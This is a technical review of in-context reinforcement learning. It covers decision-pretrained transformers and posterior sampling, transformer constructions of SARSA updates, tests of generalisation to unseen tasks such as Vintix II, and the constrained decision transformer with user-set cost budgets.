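In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict the optimal action, rather than the source algorithm's next action as AD does. Each training example has three parts from one task: a context $D$ of transitions, which may come from random actions; a separate query state $s$; and the optimal action $a^*$ in that state. Training minimises $-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D)$ for contexts of every length up to a maximum.

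Training therefore requires knowing the optimal actions. These are easy to work out in a dark room, because the designer placed the goal. When the optimal actions are unknown, the actions of an agent already trained on the task with ordinary RL work nearly as well.

Lee and colleagues used a 10 by 10 dark room and held out 20 of its 100 goals, so the test goals were unseen but lay in the same room as the training goals. Given a context of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, DPT reached an average return of 61.5. If the context contained a single transition into the goal, DPT went straight there. AD did worse with random data because it was trained only to improve on the behaviour in its context, not to find the best behaviour. DPT also solved new rooms faster than AD when both started with an empty context.

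DPT learns to explore even though every label in its training is the action of an agent that already knows where the goal is. It does so because it behaves like a classical method called posterior sampling, known as Thompson sampling in its simplest setting. The method keeps a probability for each possible task, given the data so far. Before each episode, it draws one task from these probabilities, acts as if that task were the true one, and then updates the probabilities with what happened. Suppose an agent has visited 15 of the 100 cells without reward. Any of the other 85 could still hold the goal, so the agent picks one of them at random and walks to it. Once it has found the goal, every draw gives that cell, so it stops exploring.

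A network trained on optimal actions ends up doing much the same. The prediction that minimises its loss is

$$M_\theta(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s),$$

where $\tau$ here stands for a task and $\pi^*_\tau$ for its optimal policy. Sampling an action from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a task from $P(\tau \mid D)$ and taking the action that is best in it.

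That is enough for one-step tasks. In longer tasks, a fresh draw at every step could send the agent left towards one possible goal and then right towards another. Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore covers a modified DPT, which also receives the states and actions of the current episode. These actions are always optimal in training, but at test time they are the model's own, so the model gives more weight to tasks in which its last few actions would have been optimal, and it keeps going in the same direction. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues warned about, but here it is useful, and it lasts only until the end of the episode, when the transitions join $D$ as ordinary evidence.

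Under the theorem's assumptions, the modified DPT produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories as posterior sampling. The theorem assumes that the network fits its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution covers every situation that arises. It also assumes that the actions in $D$ depend only on earlier observations, not on hidden knowledge of the task. Random exploration meets this last condition, but expert demonstrations do not. The DPT in the dark-room experiments lacks the extra input, so it only approximates posterior sampling.

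A bound on regret follows. Regret is the return lost over $K$ episodes compared with the optimal policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\mathcal{C}\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Because this grows with $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The constant $\mathcal{C}$ is the largest factor by which any task is more likely at test time than in training. For a task that could not have occurred in training, $\mathcal{C}$ is infinite and the bound is empty.

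### A learning algorithm, or recognition of a known task?

A rising return shows that a model is adapting, but doesn't show how. One possibility is that its forward pass (the computation from input to output) carries out an RL algorithm, for instance by estimating values from the rewards in the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this as a hypothesis, while *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers it the "only plausible explanation". The other possibility is that the model identifies which of its training tasks the new one resembles and applies a policy already stored in its weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes its own model in similar terms, as a transformer that first extracts information about the task from the context and then chooses an action based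 on it.

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, because posterior sampling is an established RL algorithm and works by narrowing down which training task the agent is in. In the dark room, a network that stores a route to each of the 81 cells would be hard to distinguish from one that computes values from scratch. The difference should appear in tasks that were not in training, where a general algorithm would keep improving but a set of stored policies would stop improving once it reached the closest match.

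Laskin and colleagues came close to such a test with a bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms with unknown payouts. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. AD did nearly as well as the classical algorithm it had imitated. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, conclude from this result that memorised training tasks cannot explain the improvement. I don't think it shows that much, because the other 5% of training rewards were under even-numbered arms, so the test tasks did appear in training, though rarely.

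Lee and colleagues' three-task dark room experiment is better evidence. They trained DPT on expert demonstrations of two tasks and, at test time, gave it demonstrations of the same two. DPT found a route to a third goal by joining parts of the two demonstrated paths. A stored policy for either task would not have been enough, though the new route was only modestly novel because its parts were familiar.

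Another possible test is to change the rewards in the context. This can detect a model that merely imitates earlier behaviour, but it can't by itself distinguish a model that runs a learned algorithm from one that looks up a task it recognises. Both need the rewards, since nothing else in a dark room reveals the goal. Distinguishing them would require both testing the model on tasks from outside the training distribution and inspecting the network's internal computation.

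### What the proofs establish

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) treats AD and DPT as two cases of one method. A context algorithm collects the data, an expert supplies the action labels, and the network learns to imitate the expert's average choice given the history. In AD the expert is the context algorithm itself, so if that algorithm is poor, the network learns a poor copy however many histories it trains on. In DPT the expert knows the task, and its average choice given the history is Thompson sampling, whatever the quality of the context data.

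For AD, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected total reward of the network differs from that of its source by at most

$$c\,T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps in the new task, $n$ the number of training histories, $\mathcal{N}$ a measure of the size of the model class, and $c$ a constant. The main assumption is that some setting of the weights imitates the expert to within $\varepsilon$. For DPT, an additional factor grows with the mismatch between the context algorithm and Thompson sampling. This factor multiplies together ratios of action probabilities from all $T$ steps, so it can become very large.

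The bound is very loose at realistic sizes. Laskin and colleagues ran AD for 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, so $T$ is 20,000. The total reward can't exceed 20,000, so the bound is informative only if the bracketed term is below 1/20,000. Ignoring the constant, that requires at least 400 million histories, and they had 2,000. The result also concerns an average over tasks drawn from the training distribution, so a model can do well on average and still fail completely on a rare task.

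Lin and colleagues then show that suitable weights exist for some well-known algorithms, including UCB-VI, which plans in a small MDP and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Their construction needs $2H+8$ layers and vectors with length on the order of $HS^2A$. For the 9 by 9 dark room, that means 48 layers and vectors of about 650,000 entries. The construction shows what a transformer can express, but it hardly describes what AD's network does.

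A much smaller construction appears in Liang and Lai (2026), *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. They show that a single attention layer can carry out one update of SARSA, a classical algorithm that estimates the value of an action as $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of weights. For each transition in the context, SARSA computes the temporal-difference error

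$$\delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w \cdot \phi_{i+1} - w \cdot \phi_i ,$$

which is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the observed reward ($\gamma$ is the discount factor). It then changes the weights to

$$w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\, \phi_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $n$ is now the number of transitions.

Liang and Lai represent each transition as a token containing $\phi_i$, $\gamma\phi_{i+1}$ and $r_{i+1}$, and add a final token containing the number 1 and the current $w$. They use linear attention, in which the weight between two tokens is a plain product. A matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones makes the product of a transition token and the final token exactly $\delta_i$. A second matrix extracts $\alpha\phi_i$ from the transition token. Attention averages the products $\alpha\delta_i\phi_i$ and adds the result to $w$, which completes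 the update. A similar layer can perform an actor-critic update, which changes a policy and a value estimate together.

Earlier proofs of this type covered only policy evaluation, which estimates how good a fixed policy is. Here the policy also improves, because the new $w$ determines how the agent behaves next, a program collects another 20 steps, and the loop repeats.

Liang and Lai also prove that training can find these weights if it starts close to them and the training tasks are rich enough. Roughly, this requires that features and rewards are bounded, that the weights and transitions vary in every direction, and that errors in the two matrices don't cancel out. In experiments, they initialised the layer with small random values and trained it on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions. The learned matrices matched the theory, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 unseen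 MDPs from the same family, the layer's returns closely followed those of SARSA. The layer also matched SARSA on a cliff-walking task from outside that family.

This is the clearest case of a transformer running an RL algorithm, but its training target was the SARSA update itself. AD and DPT are trained only to predict actions, and the proof does not show that their networks learn a similar algorithm. The type of attention also matters. In Liang and Lai's tests, a single layer with softmax attention, the normalised kind used in ordinary transformers, fell short of real SARSA. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives a construction for softmax attention, but only for policy evaluation, and leaves sampled trajectories and control to future work.

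*Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again relies on an assumption about how rich the tasks are. It also notes that training on the final output alone cannot uniquely identify the temporal-difference rule. Good outputs are therefore weak evidence about the computation that produced them.

### Rewards in the context of a language model

Large language models can also improve over repeated attempts, though they have had no training on the learning histories of RL agents. Song, Moeini and colleagues put all of a model's earlier answers to a problem into its input, each with a numerical reward, and asked for another answer. They instructed the model to try something new, to build on its best attempts, or to choose between the two. They report that answers improved as the context grew, in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, competition mathematics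 and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Performance fell when they left out the rewards, which they take as a sign of RL.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* when they tested Qwen-3.5-9B on two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld. They kept the model's earlier attempts in the input but reversed the rewards, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. The model still improved almost as much as with true rewards, and in all these conditions it did better than with no earlier attempts. It also tended to copy its earlier programs. With ten of them in the input, 34.3% of its outputs matched one, compared with 16.3% when they were not shown.

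They then showed six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each programming problem. True rewards helped more than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. That count probably understates the effect, because ties count as insensitivity to reward and are likely when a model solves a problem under every condition. But in 213 of the combinations, the earlier attempts brought no improvement even with true rewards.

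The two studies may disagree partly because they used different models. Song, Moeini and colleagues ran their arithmetic puzzles on GPT-4.1, while Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models. The finding about imitation doesn't apply to AD or DPT in the dark room, because a model that ignored its rewards there would have no way of finding the goal.

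## What counts as an unseen task, and how far generalisation reaches

Unseen tasks can help show whether a model has learned a general algorithm or only recognises its training tasks, but they have to be new in some substantial way. An unseen task may differ only slightly from the training tasks. For example, if the robot has practised with the far door at 4 metres and at 5 metres along the wall, a door at 4.5 metres counts as an unseen task.

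It helps to keep four grades of novelty apart:

- A new value inside the training range, such as the door at 4.5 metres.
- A value outside the range, such as a door at 9 metres when no training door stood beyond 6.
- A new arrangement or combination of familiar parts. The robot can push boxes and can drive through doors, and now a box blocks the door.
- A new domain. The same network has to run the building's heating, with different sensors and different controls.

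The list is not ranked by difficulty. Reaching a door at 9 metres may only require the robot to keep driving, while a robot may fail at a blocked door even if it has mastered both of the skills it needs.

Most of the successes described so far, including Prompt-DT's with new target speeds and DPT's in the dark room, belong to the mildest grade.

### The chessboard objection

In a dark room environment, every goal position counts as a separate task, so testing on held-out positions counts as testing on unseen tasks. Moeini and colleagues object that such a test may require only interpolation. Suppose the training goals are all on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals are all on the white ones. No test goal appeared in training, but every white square has black neighbours, and a network that has learned to reach those neighbours can reach the white square by interpolating between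 the behaviours it learned.

The dark-room results still have some value despite this objection, because the model has to search for a goal it can't see, remember where it was, and go back there. But the held-out goals are so close to familiar ones that we can't tell from these results whether the model could cope with a goal in a part of the room that had none during training.

The same applies to most tests with target speeds. Moeini and colleagues use such tests themselves, holding out speed multipliers from a grid that runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05. They call these tasks unseen but in-distribution and treat them as the easier half of their benchmark.

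### From the centre to the edge

For the harder half, they shift where things appear. The agent starts in the centre $c$ of a 9 by 9 grid. In training, an obstacle appears in cell $x$ with a probability that falls with distance from the centre, and in testing with one that rises:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \propto e^{-\alpha\, d(x,c)}, \qquad P_{\text{test}}(x) \propto e^{+\alpha\, d(x,c)} .$$

Goals follow the same pattern, as do the goals and obstacles in a continuous version with simulated robots. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly positions cluster.

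Moeini and colleagues support the claim that this requires extrapolation by proving that the total variation distance between the training and test distributions approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It approaches 1 here because, in the limit, every training position is the centre cell and every test position is a corner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, goes to infinity as well.

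The experiments, however, use $\alpha = 0.5$. At that value every cell can hold a goal in both training and testing. Working the formula through for a single goal on the 9 by 9 grid gives a distance of about 0.49. Some 42% of training goals fall outside the central 5 by 5 block, and about one test goal in eight falls inside it. (The proof in the appendix squares the distance $d$, which would put over 90% of test goals in the four corners and leave almost no overlap. How far the split separates training from testing therefore depends on which version the code uses.)

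A more basic problem is that total variation distance measures overlap, and test goals can lie between training goals without overlapping them. In the chessboard example, the training and test goals share no squares, so their distance is exactly 1 and their divergence is infinite. By the proposition's measure, the split that Moeini and colleagues criticise is therefore already as strict as a split can be. Their own split is harder because its test goals tend to lie farther from the start than its training goals do, and the proposition doesn't capture this geometric difference.

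The SCARED method earned more reward and incurred less cost on these edge tasks as its history grew. This is good evidence that a model can cope when rare situations become common, but weaker evidence about positions that training never covered.

### Demonstration prompts outside the range

Xu and colleagues ran a small test of extrapolation for Prompt-DT. They trained on eight directions in Ant-dir and tested on three others, two below the smallest training angle and one above the largest. They state in the abstract that Prompt-DT "can generalize to out-of-distribution (OOD) environments".

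The learning curves are less encouraging. Prompt-DT did better than the methods without a prompt, but its returns varied widely, and prompted behaviour cloning, which leaves return-to-go out of the history, scored highest. So the prompt seems to help outside the range, but this experiment doesn't suggest that the rest of the decision transformer does. Cloning may have scored higher because it doesn't use a target return, which could be set wrongly for an unfamiliar task, though Xu and colleagues don't test this.

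The paper attributes the spread to differences in return between the three test directions and to the sparser training tasks. The sparser training is a weakness in the design, because the usual Ant-dir experiment has 45 training directions and this one has eight, so the model faced unfamiliar angles and a much smaller training set at the same time. Directions also form a circle, so if the training angles spread around most of it, a test direction beyond the last training angle lies between the last and the first, and the test measures how well the model interpolates between them.

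Xu and colleagues report that Prompt-DT and prompted cloning both failed to generalise on Meta-World's ML10 benchmark, where the test skills differ from the ten training skills, even with prompts taken from expert demonstrations. They give no scores, and call for better prompts and algorithms for complex compositional tasks. Song, Wang and colleagues report better ML10 scores, but they used only the ten training skills, so the two results cover different grades of novelty and don't conflict.

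### Ten domains in one network

*Vintix II*, from April 2026, is the broadest recent test. It trains a DPT with 928 million parameters on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks.

The main change from the original DPT is an output layer that uses flow matching, which learns to move a random starting point step by step to a plausible action. This avoids the averaging problem of the two-door rooms, because when two different actions are both good, repeated samples can land on either. As the context grows from nothing to 500 steps of demonstration, the samples cluster more tightly, as expected if the model is narrowing down the task.

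The 46 held-out tasks come from nine of the ten domains. In the tenth, MuJoCo locomotion, the model is tested on its training tasks with altered physics. The table below compares scores from an empty context with scores from up to 2,500 steps of demonstration. A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Figures marked "overall" in the right-hand column are for the whole domain, and all others are for single tasks.

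| Domain | What is new in testing | Grade | Empty context | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | mixed climate, after hot and cool | roughly inside the range | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.92 overall |
| Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant) | setpoints 80 to 100, after 0 to 75 | outside the range | 1.0 on all five | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MuJoCo (locomotion) | higher viscosity, gravity changed by 10% | outside the range | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
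| CityLearn (energy in homes) | the last two months of the year | outside the range, in time | 0.8 on all four | 0.78 overall |
| MetaDrive (driving) | new layouts of familiar road segments | new arrangement | 0.9 to 1.0 | 1.02 overall |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | six new puzzles | new arrangement | 0.0 to 0.4; one at 1.0 | −0.1 to 0.4; one at 1.0 |
| ControlGym (control problems) | a new aircraft, cable and wave equation | mixed | 1.0, 1.0 and −4.5 | 1.00 overall |
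| Meta-World (robot arm) | five new skills | new combination | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| HumEnv (humanoid body) | three new poses or movements | new combination | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | five new skills, four of them testable | new combination | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |

The model performed surprisingly well on values outside the training range. Without any demonstration, it matched the demonstrator on Industrial-Benchmark at setpoints that training had never reached. This is the clearest extrapolation in the set, since the setpoint is a single number and all the test values lie on one side of the training values. It is unclear whether the model adapted to the new setpoints, because one way of running the plant might suit every setpoint, and *Vintix II* doesn't report how well a policy that ignored the setpoint would score. On CityLearn,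 the score fell in a more ordinary way, from 1.0 on all twenty training months to 0.8 on all four later ones.

MetaDrive has the best overall score, but two of its four test roads may also appear in training, with the only difference being whether there are cones on them. This assumes that the number in a task's name identifies its road, as the naming scheme suggests.

The model did much worse on tasks that needed new skills. On Bi-DexHands, it scored well below a random policy when it had to close a door that opens outwards, and 2,500 steps of demonstration barely helped. A fifth task, passing an object from hand to hand, couldn't run and counts as 0. In Kinetix, the model solved one of the six new puzzles and scored 0.4 or less on the others. It scored 0.2 or less on all three HumEnv tasks. One of those, a rotation, appears under the same name among the training tasks, so its novelty is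 doubtful too.

Novelty can't fully explain the model's low scores on unseen HumEnv tasks, because it also scored below 0.5 on seven of the twelve training tasks, even with demonstrations. A low score on an unseen task is evidence of poor generalisation only if the model could do the training tasks. Kinetix and Meta-World meet this condition, since with demonstrations the model came close to the demonstrator's performance on nearly all of their training tasks.

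Averages can also hide severe failures. From an empty context, the model matched the demonstrator on two of the three ControlGym test problems, but on the third, a Schrödinger equation, it scored −4.5, far worse than random. *Vintix II* nevertheless describes ControlGym as one of eight domains where an empty context does about as well as demonstrations, and the domain's score with demonstrations was 100%. The domain scores are interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps outliers from distorting a comparison, but it can also remove the failures most relevant to safety.

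### What demonstrations add

In those eight domains, the two scores can be equal because both are low, as in HumEnv and most of Kinetix. Where both are high, the model may have adapted quickly from its own experience, or the new tasks may have needed hardly any adaptation. On the training tasks of MuJoCo, MetaDrive, ControlGym and Kinetix, the model performed nearly as well as the demonstrator in its first episode, so it can often act well with almost no information about the task.

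Meta-World is the clearest exception. Hand insertion scored 0.1 from an empty context and 1.0 with demonstrations. Door unlocking rose from 0.2 to 0.9, and door locking from 0.6 to 1.0. Bin picking and box closing scored zero with or without demonstrations. *Vintix II* cites earlier arguments that models should not be expected to master this split without extra information, and it acknowledges that current models explore poorly at test time.

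These figures suggest that a prompt may do more than identify the task, because 2,500 steps cover 25 whole episodes of the new skill, whereas Prompt-DT's prompt has only five steps. Three of the five skills became feasible only, or mainly, with these demonstrations in the context, and longer prompts raised the Meta-World score further. The scores alone don't show whether the model learned something from the demonstrations that it hadn't learned in training, or assembled the skill from movements it already had. The second explanation is plausible because the 45 training skills include opening doors, turning dials and placing pegs.

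With 25 demonstrations per task, *Vintix II* reports a normalised return 8.2% higher than REGENT's on the five new Meta-World skills. REGENT, a generalist agent from Sridhar and colleagues (2025), retrieves relevant parts of the demonstrations while it acts, whereas the Vintix II model uses only what is in its context. The comparison isn't controlled, because REGENT's figures come from its original paper. *Vintix II* normalises its scores against stronger demonstrators for some skills, which lowers them. It also keeps the goal fixed across episodes, whereas REGENT's goals moved. A fixed goal gives the model fewer goal positions to learn from in training, but presumably lets the demonstrations show the goal it has to reach.

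*Vintix II* also tests its model on the 45 training skills with goal positions excluded from training, the mildest form of novelty. Starting from an empty context, the model reached 85% of the demonstrator's performance, 3% more than REGENT with 100 demonstrations. The same network on the same robot arm can therefore handle new goals for trained skills without demonstrations, but it fails at some new skills even with 25.

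### Does learning from logs limit the reach?

Most of these networks learned from logs, and results from 2023 suggest that this restricted them. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues trained several kinds of method on a limited number of video-game levels and shopping instructions, then tested them on new ones. Offline methods did worse than online RL on the new levels. Behaviour cloning beat both offline RL and sequence models such as the decision transformer. More varied data improved every offline method's performance on new levels, but more data of the same kind did not.

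Their sequence models had no demonstration of the new level, so the result doesn't directly apply to prompted models. Later results are broadly consistent with the emphasis on variety. Given demonstrations, Vintix II scored 63% higher on the new Meta-World skills than its predecessor, Vintix. It was trained on 3.2 times as much data, from a wider range of domains. But Vintix used algorithm distillation and Vintix II uses DPT, so the gain has at least two possible causes.

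The gap between offline and online training seems to persist. In Moeini and colleagues' experiments, a version of algorithm distillation trained on logs performed almost as well as their online-trained network in the grid world, but fell further behind in the more complex environments. Again, the two methods differ in more than their data source.

### A new domain

All ten domains in *Vintix II* appeared in training. The model cannot be tested on a new domain because each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls has its own input and output layers, and a new domain would have none. For the same reason, the model couldn't attempt the hand-to-hand task in Bi-DexHands, whose sensors and controls match no group in training. *Vintix II* lists this among its limitations. A model trained this way only to control robots could not control a heating system, however good its general learning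 ability.

In 2023, Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer only on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, and it then adapted in context to other bodies, including a two-legged runner and a pole balanced on a cart. *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) describes this result as initial evidence without a formal explanation, and proposes one.

Their theory covers only policy evaluation, with $V(s)$ standing for the value of state $s$. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. Theirs is $\kappa(x,y) = e^{x \cdot y / h}$, where the temperature $h$ controls how quickly similarity changes from one state to another. The method estimates the value of a state from its similarity to the states in the context, and improves the estimate by repeating the update

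$$V_{m+1}(s) = V_m(s) + \eta \sum_t \delta_t\, \kappa(s_t, s),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error familiar from SARSA, computed here from the current estimate $V_m$. If the robot earns more than expected at one spot, the update raises the estimate for every state according to its similarity to that spot.

He et al. prove that one transformer layer with two attention heads can perform one such update, so $L$ layers can perform $L$ updates. One head computes how the estimate changes for the current state, and the other computes how it changes for the next state. The construction resembles Liang and Lai's layer for SARSA, except that it uses the similarity function instead of a fixed list of features. The weights are the same for every task because all task-specific information comes from the states and rewards in the context.

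This suggests how one network could serve several domains, but the method guarantees accurate values only for tasks whose true value function belongs to a set of functions determined by the kernel, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Two domains can therefore use the same weights if their value functions both lie in this space. If value changes gradually from state to state in one domain and abruptly in another, the two domains may need different temperatures. The temperature is part of the fixed weights, so the network can't adjust it to the context.

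The experiments by He and colleagues are more modest than their paper's title suggests. Each "domain" is one Meta-World skill, such as placing an object on a shelf, and every skill uses the same robot arm. By the standard of *Vintix II*, all five skills belong to one domain. He and colleagues also set the attention weights by hand, following their construction, and trained only the step sizes. Four of the skills were picking and placing, the same with a wall in the way, placing on a shelf, and sliding a plate. A network tuned on one of these worked on the other three, but failed on the fifth skill, pressing a button, which needed a very different kernel setting.

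Both the successes and the failure agree with the theory, but only a set of step sizes carried over from one skill to another. The networks also estimated values only for states early in an episode, because the value function jumps too abruptly elsewhere, and the construction does not choose actions. The condition is also hard to check before using a model in a new domain, because it concerns the true value function, which the network is meant to estimate.

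## A cost budget given as an input

Nearly all of these tests measured only reward. A model that finds the door in a new room may still drive through every wet patch on the way. In 2023 Liu and colleagues extended the decision transformer into the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which takes a cost budget as well as a target return. The user can change the budget after training.

Most earlier methods for learning safe behaviour from logged data built the cost limit into the training objective, so changing the limit required retraining. They also had to estimate a policy's expected cost from trajectories produced by other policies. Training compares this estimate with a fixed limit, so even a small error can make the policy unsafe or needlessly conservative. An estimate of return, by contrast, still ranks policies correctly if it is off by the same amount for every policy.

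### How the constrained decision transformer works

CDT adds a fourth token to each time step, the cost-to-go,

$$\hat{C}_t = c_t + c_{t+1} + \dots + c_T ,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The program treats this token like the return-to-go, except that at test time the user sets its first value to the budget. A robot with a budget of 3 that spends one step on a wet patch continues with a cost-to-go of 2. This works only if the robot can measure its costs immediately, which Liu and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

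An ordinary decision transformer with this extra token went over budget in all five of their test tasks. CDT therefore makes two further changes.

It replaces the single predicted action with a normal distribution, from which the program samples. The loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) - \lambda\, H[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)],$$

where $o_t$ holds the tokens of the last $K$ steps, $H$ is the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Liu and colleagues conjecture that randomness limits the damage from actions that the log does not cover. In their example, three actions pay 1, 2 and 3. The first two cost nothing, while the third costs 10 and never appears in the log. A model that extrapolates from the first two may wrongly rate the third as both safe and best. A deterministic policy then takes it every time, at a cost of 10. A policy that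 chooses in proportion to reward takes it half the time, for an average cost of 5. That is better, though hardly safe.

CDT also changes the training data, because a user may ask for a return and a cost that cannot both be met. Suppose the best logged crossing with a cost of at most 2 earned 3 points and cost 1, and the user asks for 5 points at a cost of 2. The network has no example of this pair and could sacrifice either target. CDT therefore creates examples:

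1. Draw a budget $\kappa$ at random between the lowest and highest cost in the log.
2. Draw a target return $\rho$ above the best return that any logged trajectory achieved at that cost.
3. Find the trajectory $\tau^*$ with the highest return among those that cost at most $\kappa$.
4. Add a copy of $\tau^*$ to the data with the same states and actions, but with $\rho - R(\tau^*)$ added to every return-to-go and $\kappa - C(\tau^*)$ added to every cost-to-go.

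For the example pair, the copy's returns-to-go increase by 2 and its costs-to-go by 1. The network learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the best crossing within the budget, so it prioritises the cost over the return.

### Results on familiar tasks

Liu and colleagues tested CDT with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the "Run" tasks, the robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for each step on which it crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit. In the "Circle" tasks, it earns reward for running in a circle wider than the safe area. The cost budget was 10 per episode. The logs covered a wide range of costs because they came from an online safe RL algorithm whose budget rose during training.

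The table gives averages over the five tasks, with cost as a multiple of the budget.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 5 |
| CDT without relabelled data | 84.97 | 1.54 | 0 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.48 | 0.74 | 4 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.02 | 4.55 | 1 (at 1.0) |
| Decision transformer with a cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 0 |
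| Cloning of the trajectories within budget | 71.04 | 0.39 | 5 |

Both changes were necessary. Car-Run inflates the average cost for deterministic actions, which reached 17.5 times the budget on that task. On the other four tasks, deterministic actions averaged 1.3 times the budget and CDT averaged 0.8, so random actions helped there too. CDT also earned 12 points more than cloning the safe trajectories, though cloning stayed further below the budget. Four methods that build the limit into training each exceeded it on at least two tasks.

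These costs are means over 60 episodes. They show that CDT met the CMDP constraint in these tests, but not how many episodes went over budget. On Drone-Circle, the mean was 0.88, so quite a few episodes could have gone over.

To test adaptation to new budgets, Liu and colleagues held the target return fixed and varied the cost target without retraining. CDT's actual cost followed the target and stayed below it, levelling off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the log. In that range, a cloned policy that received the budget as part of its state did worse, with much higher costs in Car-Run and lower rewards elsewhere. CDT's levelling off is reassuring, but a model can stay within a looser budget simply by behaving as before. A budget tighter than any in the log would be a harder test, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that achieving zero violations remains difficult.

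A new budget on a known task is also a much weaker test than a new task. The robot's dynamics, its rewards and the places where it incurs costs stay the same. Only the budget changes, the log contains behaviour for many budgets, and the user enters the new one directly. In a new room the wet patches may be somewhere else, and the model cannot infer their location from a cost-to-go of 3.

### Why asking for a low cost does not secure it

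Suppose the robot can cross the room by a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut pays 2. It costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, when the robot slips. The detour pays 1 and always costs 0. A log of 100 crossings, half by each route, would typically look like this:

| Route | Return | Cost | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, no slip | 2 | 0 | 45 |
| Shortcut, slip | 2 | 10 | 5 |
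| Detour | 1 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose a user asks for a return of 2 and a cost of 0. Of the 100 crossings in the log, 45 match this request, and all of them used the shortcut. A model that has learned the log perfectly therefore takes the shortcut every time. Its mean cost is 1, and one episode in ten costs 10. A log of a million crossings would give the same result, because the accidents have a different cost label and so never match the request.

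The relabelling in CDT doesn't help here, because the log already contains the requested pair. It makes things slightly worse, because the best trajectory within budget for a request of 3 points at a cost of 0 is a lucky shortcut, and relabelling creates more examples of it.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the general formula for models that condition on a return. With a cost target added, it becomes

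$$\pi(a \mid s, \rho, \kappa) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(\rho, \kappa \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(\rho, \kappa \mid s)} ,$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy that produced the log. The model starts from the habits in the log and gives more weight to actions that often led to the requested outcome. It does not compare their average costs.

Asking for zero cost would give only weak protection even if the detour earned the same reward of 2 as the shortcut. The request would match 45 shortcuts and 50 detours, so the model would still take the shortcut 47% of the time. The mean cost would fall only from 0.5, the log's average, to 0.47.

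In the original example, the user could get the detour by asking for a return of 1 and a cost of 0. To do that, the user must already know that 2 points cannot be earned safely.

### When a target is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned model comes close to its target under three conditions. They also assume unlimited data, a network that can fit it perfectly, and rewards between 0 and 1. Let $f(s)$ be the target return in state $s$, and let $H$ now be the number of steps in an episode.

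- Return coverage: from every starting state $s_1$, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the logged episodes achieve exactly the target $f(s_1)$.
- Near determinism: for every state and action, the probability that the reward or next state differs from a fixed prediction is at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
- Consistency: the target falls by each reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The decision transformer's subtraction rule ensures this.

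The expected return then falls short of the average target by at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2 .$$

If the environment is fully deterministic, the log covers the target, and the target equals the best achievable return, the model is optimal.

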